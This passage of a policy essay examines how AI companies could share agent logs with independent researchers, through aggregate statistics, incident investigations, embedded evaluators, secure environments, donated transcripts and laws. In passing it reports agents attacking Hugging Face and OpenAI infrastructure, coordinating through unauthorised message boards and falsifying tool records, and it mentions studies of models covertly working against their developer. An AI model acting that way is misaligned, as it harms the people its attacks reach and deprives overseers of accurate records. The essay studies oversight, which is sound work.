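Competition law is a narrower obstacle. Rival companies can break it by exchanging information, such as the prices they plan to charge, that helps them coordinate instead of competing. If ten insurers pooled their raw transcripts, each could learn how much the others would pay for a repair, and the project might cause the kind of collusion it was meant to detect.

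That is a sound reason not to give rivals one another's transcripts. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an independent research group that receives each company's records separately and publishes only combined or older figures. Rivals already share some safety information. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as operating through a voluntary information-sharing agreement. That agreement doesn't settle whether its members could lawfully exchange transcripts full of customers' prices.

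### A negotiation between two companies' agents

These reasons for holding records back are easier to address when a record belongs to one company. If a person asks a chatbot to improve a letter of complaint, the provider can remove the names and a researcher can still judge the chatbot's advice. Records that involve agents from different companies are harder to release.

The insurer lends dehumidifiers to customers with flooded homes. On 2 May, its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent to buy 500 dehumidifiers. The supplier's agent asks the manufacturer's agent when more stock will arrive. The insurer's agent has a confidential quote from a rival supplier.

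| Step | What the records contain | Whose secret it is | What researchers lose if someone removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer's agent may pay up to $240 a unit | The insurer's | Whether the agent kept to its limit |
| 2 | A rival supplier has offered $238 | The rival supplier's | Why $235 looked like a good price |
| 3 | The manufacturer's agent writes that the next batch ships on "5/12" | The manufacturer's | The ambiguous date |
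| 4 | The supplier's agent reasons that no stock will come before 5 December, and raises its price from $210 to $235 | The supplier's, and that of the developer of its model | Whether the agent misread the date or lied |
| 5 | The supplier's agent tells the insurer's agent that there will be no more stock until December | The supplier's and the insurer's | The false statement |
| 6 | The insurer's agent buys 500 units at $235 | The supplier's and the insurer's | The cost of the failure |

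The manufacturer meant 12 May. The insurer paid $25 too much for each unit, or $12,500 in total. If the insurer had only its own log, it would suspect deception, because the supplier's agent said something false and profited from it. Steps 3 and 4, which are in the supplier's log, are evidence of a communication failure instead.

Researchers who wanted both logs would need permission from six parties. The records contain secrets of the insurer, the supplier, the manufacturer and the rival supplier, and the two developers whose models power the negotiating agents may object to releasing the models' chains of thought. The insurer has never dealt with the manufacturer, and the rival supplier may not know that its quote appears in a transcript. If each party had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. For a record that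 involved only the insurer and one developer, it would be 64 per cent.

Removing the names doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the insurer calls the supplier "Company A" in its log, and the supplier calls the manufacturer "Company A" in its own. A researcher who combined the logs would think one company had promised new stock and then denied it, which would look like a lie. If both companies wrote "company" in place of every name, the researcher couldn't tell who had said what to whom.

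A trusted third party could replace each company's name with a code that stays the same in every log. That would preserve the links between a company's records, but it would also make identifying the company more damaging. Anyone in the trade who knew which insurer had bought 500 dehumidifiers in May could work out its code and use it to look up all the insurer's other negotiations.

Other disguises work for some details and fail for others. Multiplying every price by the same secret number would hide the real prices and still show that the insurer paid about 12 per cent more than it should have. But moving every date forward by ten days would turn "5/12" into "5/22", which nobody could read as a day in December, so the record would no longer show the cause of the failure.

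The case for publishing such a negotiation in full is therefore weak. Letting a few researchers read the original is much easier to justify, because disguising details to protect the companies in a public version can make the failure impossible to diagnose. But the supplier can't consent for the manufacturer, and would be right to refuse access if it had promised the manufacturer confidentiality.

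### Who pays and who benefits

Even a company with no legal obstacle may have little reason to open its records. Suppose the insurer spends $300,000 on lawyers and engineers to prepare a year of logs, and the resulting study saves each of 40 insurers $50,000 in wrong payments. The industry saves $2 million, but the insurer that opened its logs loses $250,000. The other 39 benefit without sharing anything, so each would prefer to wait for someone else to go first. If all 40 split the bill, each would pay $7,500 to save $50,000.

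The sums leave out the harm to the first company's reputation, which could be its largest loss. For a while it would be the only insurer with a published failure rate, so it could look less reliable than its rivals even if their agents made more mistakes.

A company will have more reason to take part if it receives something its rivals don't. A law firm that advised METR on a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI says METR prepared a private report for each company (Neal & Leroy, 2026). In the insurance example, a private report would have to be worth more than $250,000 to cover the insurer's loss. It might be worth that much if it identified a costly fault in the insurer's own system, but the insurer can't know whether it will before paying for the study.

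The incentive problem can also affect what researchers write. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure is useful, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The concern is reasonable, because a severe report on one incident could lose researchers access to later ones. But if they made their reports too gentle to keep that access, the public would get a false picture of every incident they covered.

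### What researchers need

Researchers who accept confidentiality also risk losing the freedom to publish, which companies have allowed to different degrees. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a confidential draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the deleted passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for classifying a model as highly capable, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

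In the July investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, but the investigators could state whether important information was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the pilot with four developers, includes a similar statement. METR says those companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

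Researchers studying failure rates may need the right to publish numbers more than the right to quote transcripts. Suppose ten insurers of equal size let researchers measure how often their agents pay the wrong amount. Five have a rate of 0.2 per cent and five a rate of 1 per cent, so the average is 0.6 per cent. If the worse five can block publication of their results after seeing them, the published average will be 0.2 per cent. An agreement to publish the totals, signed before anyone knows them, would prevent this without revealing any prompts.

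Independence also depends on who chooses the questions. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and added one of their seven questions, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood Research, the topics excluded by the agreement included how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had extended. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which few academic groups could have afforded themselves.

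A commenter on the LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticized OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have, required by law if companies wouldn't grant it. The criticism is fair about publication, since outsiders have to trust the investigators about what they can't see. It is less persuasive about access, because OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data to fill gaps they had found.

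Researchers who keep copies of sensitive records must also protect them. METR (2026) sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity. The most sensitive class covers information about companies' internal incidents, and the second most sensitive covers results from private models and hidden chains of thought. Two security problems in 2026 showed how demanding it is to protect such data.

In March, an attacker got into an application that a METR researcher had put online and stole a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which METR had received for free. METR didn't notice at first because it was accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

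The second problem involved data closer to the records that companies worry about. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a flaw in its online transcript viewer could have let outsiders read unpublished data. That data included some transcripts from sensitive models, which were in the viewer's database by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes that nobody used it to obtain private data. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and expanded its monitoring.

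These incidents give companies a good reason not to hand out copies of the records, even to researchers they trust, but the same reason doesn't apply to letting researchers read them on the company's own systems. This kind of access would spare a university group much of the expense, but the group would still depend on the company for data. In July, the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each additional dataset.

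## Ways of opening the records to researchers

If researchers read a company's records on the company's computers, the company doesn't have to share copies, but it keeps a good deal of control over the research. It may decide which transcripts the researchers see and which findings they can publish, and those decisions limit what the researchers can test. The table compares six arrangements that companies already use or could adopt.

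| Arrangement | Who chooses the data | Who may publish | What it can test best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | The company | The company | How common frequent behaviour is |
| Investigation after an incident | The company, though investigators can ask for more | Investigators, after the company's redactions | Whether a failure mode exists and how it works |
| Embedded evaluators | Both sides, by agreement | Usually the evaluators, after redactions | The same, plus rates if they can sample at random |
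| Secure research environment | Researchers, within an approved project | Researchers, after a privacy check | Rates, and causes if versions of the system differ |
| Donated transcripts | The donors | Anyone with the data | Whether a failure mode exists |
| Confidential reports | The people who report | The body that runs the scheme | Whether a failure mode exists, with clues about its cause |

Who chooses the data matters most for rates, because researchers can't calculate one from records that someone picked for their contents.

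### Aggregate statistics

A company reveals the least if it publishes totals and keeps the transcripts private. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that summarises what people use Claude for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, divides the system into stages.

1. A language model reads the conversation and describes one aspect of it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out anything that identifies her, so the description might be "help with appealing against an insurance decision".
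2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, so hers joins other appeals. It removes any group with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A model writes a summary of each remaining group.
4. A model acting as an auditor scores each summary for privacy. A summary with names or locations gets 1, and one with only general details gets 5.

The original version has a fifth stage, which arranges the groups in a hierarchy so that people can browse them.

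Clio's main advantage for research is that it can process a random sample of all conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can estimate how often failures occur. But Clio also removes small groups of conversations, which can hide rare failures completely. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations contain a coordination failure between agents, and Clio sorts these into 20 groups of five by topic, such as insurance claims or hotel bookings. If it removes groups smaller than 50 conversations, it removes all 20, and the published results contain no coordination failures.

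The results would look the same if each group had 49 failures, so a reader couldn't tell whether there had been no failures or 980 in total. But if all 100 failures had concerned insurance claims, they would have formed one group and passed the threshold.

Anthropic could avoid this by counting all coordination failures together before sorting them by subject. A total of 100 would pass the threshold without identifying anyone. However, a model judge that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other conversations would add about 10,000 false positives to the 100 real failures. Someone would need to read a sample of the flagged conversations to correct the total, but Clio is meant to provide information about conversations without people reading them.

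A lower threshold would preserve more rare failures but make people easier to identify. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's own paper on the system, acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages, especially if the safeguards' failures are correlated. A second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first, as with the insurer's two reviewers. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to keep the threshold high.

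Anthropic also chooses what to ask the model about a conversation, and it could let outside researchers write the question. A researcher might ask whether an agent repeated work that another agent had already finished, and Anthropic could publish the answer without showing anyone a transcript.

### Investigators on the premises

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 in free model credits. The main restrictions were that OpenAI could redact non-public information, allowed at most 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, and excluded its safeguards from the scope.

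Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. OpenAI had picked these first transcripts for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. This was a serious flaw because the method can miss agents that organised the work or built the tools.

To find out how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

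A gap this large especially harms research on groups of agents. If records were missing at random, a dataset covering 30 per cent of agents' activity would contain both sides of only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) of exchanges between two agents, compared with 81 per cent for a dataset covering 90 per cent of activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, raising the set's coverage of board activity to just over 90 per cent. The investigators could now trace most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, sort the messages by project and work out the order of events. They also found that agents had falsified tool records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

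The investigators' freedom to describe the limits of their data probably helped them get more of it. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to use the existing set and state its limits, because collecting the rest would take substantial time. In the next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts might omit important events. OpenAI then invited them back to study a more complete set.

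The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could rerun the agents with solvable tasks or without a message board to see whether they still attacked. Even with better transcripts, the investigators could describe what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but couldn't test causes by experiment.

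### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in late July, around the time it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or at least review the investigation of the worst ones. The middle column of the table is based on The Decoder's account.

| Part of the investigation | METR's proposal | The engagement at OpenAI |
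|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The main model was unavailable |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
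| Planned remedies | Assess whether they would address the cause | Out of scope |

The proposal also includes removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether its behaviour changes. That would be a strong test of whether training had taught agents to help one another, but it could be very expensive for a large model.

METR accepted that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the engagement provided them within a month. Critics still thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI chose dates that left out the message boards agents had used since May and the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

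Giving AI investigators the same access as accident investigators would take that choice away from the company. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board decides what probably caused the accident and publishes its own report. A board with similar powers over AI companies could have included the events of May.

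Such a board might also reduce companies' fear of liability, since American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Accident investigators can establish what happened in a crash in great detail, but they need records of ordinary flights to say how often the same fault occurs without causing one. An AI accident board would likewise need records of ordinary runs.

### Embedded evaluators

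An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on company procedures that outsiders can't check by testing only the model, such as whether monitors cover every place where agents run.

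In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

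Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

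OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with three of OpenAI's arrangements. It draws partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
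|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data or model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
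| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

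Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, but it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues it falls short of Altman's promise.

The terms the assessors work under support that judgement. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. It also reports that Apollo Research can speak only with staff OpenAI selects.

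Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) interviews Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the wiki posts. She says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, its staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

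The limits on conversation could affect the data as well as the interviews. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had built its datasets. An evaluator who can't talk freely to the people who keep the logs may not learn that a dataset is incomplete or that a better one exists. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that Apollo Research can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

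The headline in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is still too sweeping, because outsiders will have some means of judging Transluce's independence even though OpenAI decides what it can access. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It isn't taking payment, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

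The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. If Wijk and colleagues had worked under it, they couldn't have published most of their findings, since most of the July attackers ran on an unreleased model. Transluce will be able to warn the board committee about such a model, but other researchers won't be able to use what it learns to test a risk framework.

Commercial ties raise a different concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

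### What embedded evaluators could measure

METR's arrangement seems the most useful of those at OpenAI for measuring how often agents coordinate without permission. METR will be able to sample transcripts from a single, defined training run and set its own priorities within it. Suppose it drew 5,000 transcripts at random and found unauthorised messages to other agents in 25. The rate would be 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if the transcripts were independent. The July transcripts can't provide such a rate because OpenAI did not select them at random.

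Randomly sampling single transcripts is a poor way to study interactions between agents. If METR drew one transcript in ten, it would have both sides of only one exchange in a hundred. It could instead choose groups of agents at random and read every transcript from each group. To study agents that communicate without permission, a group would have to include every agent with access to the same shared storage, since the developer wouldn't know in advance which agents had made contact.

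Apollo Research will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear case could refute the claim, but confirming it would be hard. If Apollo checked 30,000 independent random runs and found no attempts, the rule of thumb for clean records implies that this result would still be compatible with up to 1,000 attempts in 10 million runs.

None of these arrangements is likely to show how ordinary commercial systems fail. Anthropic keeps customer data, which would include records like the insurer's burst-pipe claim, off limits even to METR, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. Embedded evaluators may learn a lot about agents in a developer's internal runs but never see two business agents misunderstand each other.

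### Secure environments, donated records and synthetic ones

Health researchers face a similar problem, since medical records are private and the questions about them often concern rare events. In Britain, a system called OpenSAFELY lets researchers write their analysis code using dummy records. The system then runs the code on real patients' records in a secure environment, without ever showing the researchers an individual record. Staff check the results for identifying details before releasing them.

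Ten insurers could set up something similar for their agents' logs. Suppose each handles 100,000 claims, and a researcher wants to count cases in which one agent opened a policy exclusion and another later paid for the excluded item. Her code finds eight such cases at each insurer. If the environment withholds any count below ten, she can't publish the individual figures, but she can publish the total of 80 in a million claims.

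This arrangement also removes small counts, as Clio does, but the researcher defines the failure and decides how to group the results. The staff still have to be careful with repeated requests. If they released the total of 80 and later a total of 72 for nine of the insurers, anyone could subtract and learn that the tenth insurer had eight.

Code works well for failures that leave a definite trace, such as a payment for an excluded item. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent misunderstood an ambiguous message. For those cases, a few approved researchers would need to read a random sample of the exchanges inside the environment, or check the labels a model judge assigned to them. Each insurer could also record which version of the system handled each claim, so that researchers could compare versions and test possible causes of failures.

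The environment needs a rule about which records each company contributes, though companies need not contribute everything. If insurers could leave out their worst month, the total would be too low even if the analysis had no errors. An outside auditor could check for omissions by comparing the number of claims each insurer contributes with its accounts.

Collecting donated transcripts takes much less organisation. WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, came from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of the chatbot. The donors' consent solves part of the privacy problem, and anyone can study the conversations. But a policyholder can donate only the conversation she had with the insurer. She has never seen the messages between the coverage agent and the orchestrator, and she can't consent to their release on behalf of the builder.

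People may also be more likely to donate their records when something has gone wrong. Suppose the agents failed in handling claims for 1,000 out of 100,000 policyholders. If 5 per cent of those policyholders donate, along with 1 per cent of everyone else, researchers receive 50 records of failures and 990 other records. The failure rate in the donated records is 4.8 per cent, almost five times the true rate of 1 per cent. The records could still provide good examples of how the agents failed.

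A company could also produce synthetic transcripts, which imitate its real logs without describing real customers. Researchers could use them to write and test code before running it on the real logs. Synthetic transcripts are much weaker evidence of what goes wrong, because the model that writes them reproduces only patterns it has learned. If nobody has noticed that agents misread "5/12", the synthetic transcripts may contain only unambiguous dates.

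### Confidential reports and outside researchers

Someone who works with agents every day may know about failures that no researcher has thought to look for. Aviation collects this kind of knowledge through a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and others describe unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported promptly, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

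NASA can credibly promise pilots confidentiality because it doesn't license or punish them. An AI reporting scheme would need a similarly neutral organisation to run it. An engineer at the insurer could then report that the coverage agent keeps leaving out exclusions, and an engineer at a bank might recognise the same fault in the bank's loan agents. Neither company would have to publish its prompts.

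Reports of this kind can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people saw it and stayed silent. American airlines therefore also pool data from routine flights in a separate programme that the nonprofit MITRE runs. Analysts can use pilots' reports to decide what to look for and the flight data to measure how often it happens. For AI agents, confidential reports could help researchers decide which problems to look for, and a secure research environment could let them measure how often those problems occur.

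Errors may also be harder to notice with AI systems than in aviation. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway usually realises it, but an adjuster who approves a wrong payment may never find out. Silent failures would therefore be rare in the reports even if they were common in the logs.

Other outsiders, like the researchers who found the agents' wiki posts, work without cooperation from companies. A company could threaten such researchers with legal action for breaking its terms of use, or close their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise to do neither. It usually applies only if researchers avoid damage, protect any personal data they come across and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish.

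A safe harbour would help people who investigate how deployed agents behave, such as those who set up a website and record what visiting agents do. It wouldn't give them a company's internal records, so they could show that agents exchange messages on public sites, but they would need the company to tell them how many agents had run.

### What the law requires

Under most AI laws that deal with incidents, companies report information to governments. These laws do much less for researchers who want to study how often agents fail together.

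| Law | Does it yield denominators? | Does it cover interactions between agents? | Does it reach researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Incident reports don't; the required logs could | Only as part of a wider duty | No, mainly authorities |
| EU code of practice for advanced models | No | Yes, as a possible source of risk | Some outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only in very serious incidents | Through an anonymised annual summary |
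| New York's RAISE Act | No | Only in very serious incidents | Not directly |
| EU rule on platform data | Yes, if researchers request them | Only where agents use a very large platform | Yes, after vetting |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to keep such records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, to national authorities. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

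Even then, the burst-pipe claim would probably fall outside these duties. The Act lists AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that handles household claims. A wrong payment of $1,300 would also be far too small to count as a serious incident. If a high-risk system kept full logs, the authorities could demand them, but an independent researcher would have no general right to see them.

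Under separate rules, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems as tendencies that can create risk, the same three failure modes as in Hammond and colleagues' framework. It also includes provisions for giving independent evaluators access and a form of safe harbour. This could produce useful tests of models, but the code includes no commitment to publish how many times developers' agents interacted or how often they failed.

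California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which many product rules don't cover.

The law defines a critical incident narrowly. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July attack qualifies, because it took place during a test, but the test was of hacking rather than deception. The public can't obtain the reports through ordinary records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, which may show how many incidents companies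 reported but not how many runs they came from.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027, but companies must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Neither state's law applies to an insurer that only uses another company's model. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers, which could give outsiders more access to the records. But an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without counting failures, and may not be free to share the transcripts with anyone else.

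Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state could demand internal documents. However, its lawyers would look for evidence that supports their claims, and a judge could seal anything containing trade secrets. The count of 80 also comes without a total to compare it with, so researchers can't calculate a rate from it.

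Of these laws, only the EU's Digital Services Act was designed to give researchers data. It covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will study a risk the law covers. The regulator can then require the platform to give them access, for example through a secure environment. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it can't refuse just because the findings might reflect badly on it.

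Since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, researchers have been able to use this procedure to request data that platforms don't publish. A group studying shopping agents could ask a very large marketplace for all the offers in a random week, which would give it a denominator for calculating rates and records of interactions between agents from different companies. The group would need some way to tell which buyers and sellers were agents. The marketplace also wouldn't have the agents' instructions or chains of thought, so the researchers might find that prices rose when agents traded with one another but be unable to tell why.
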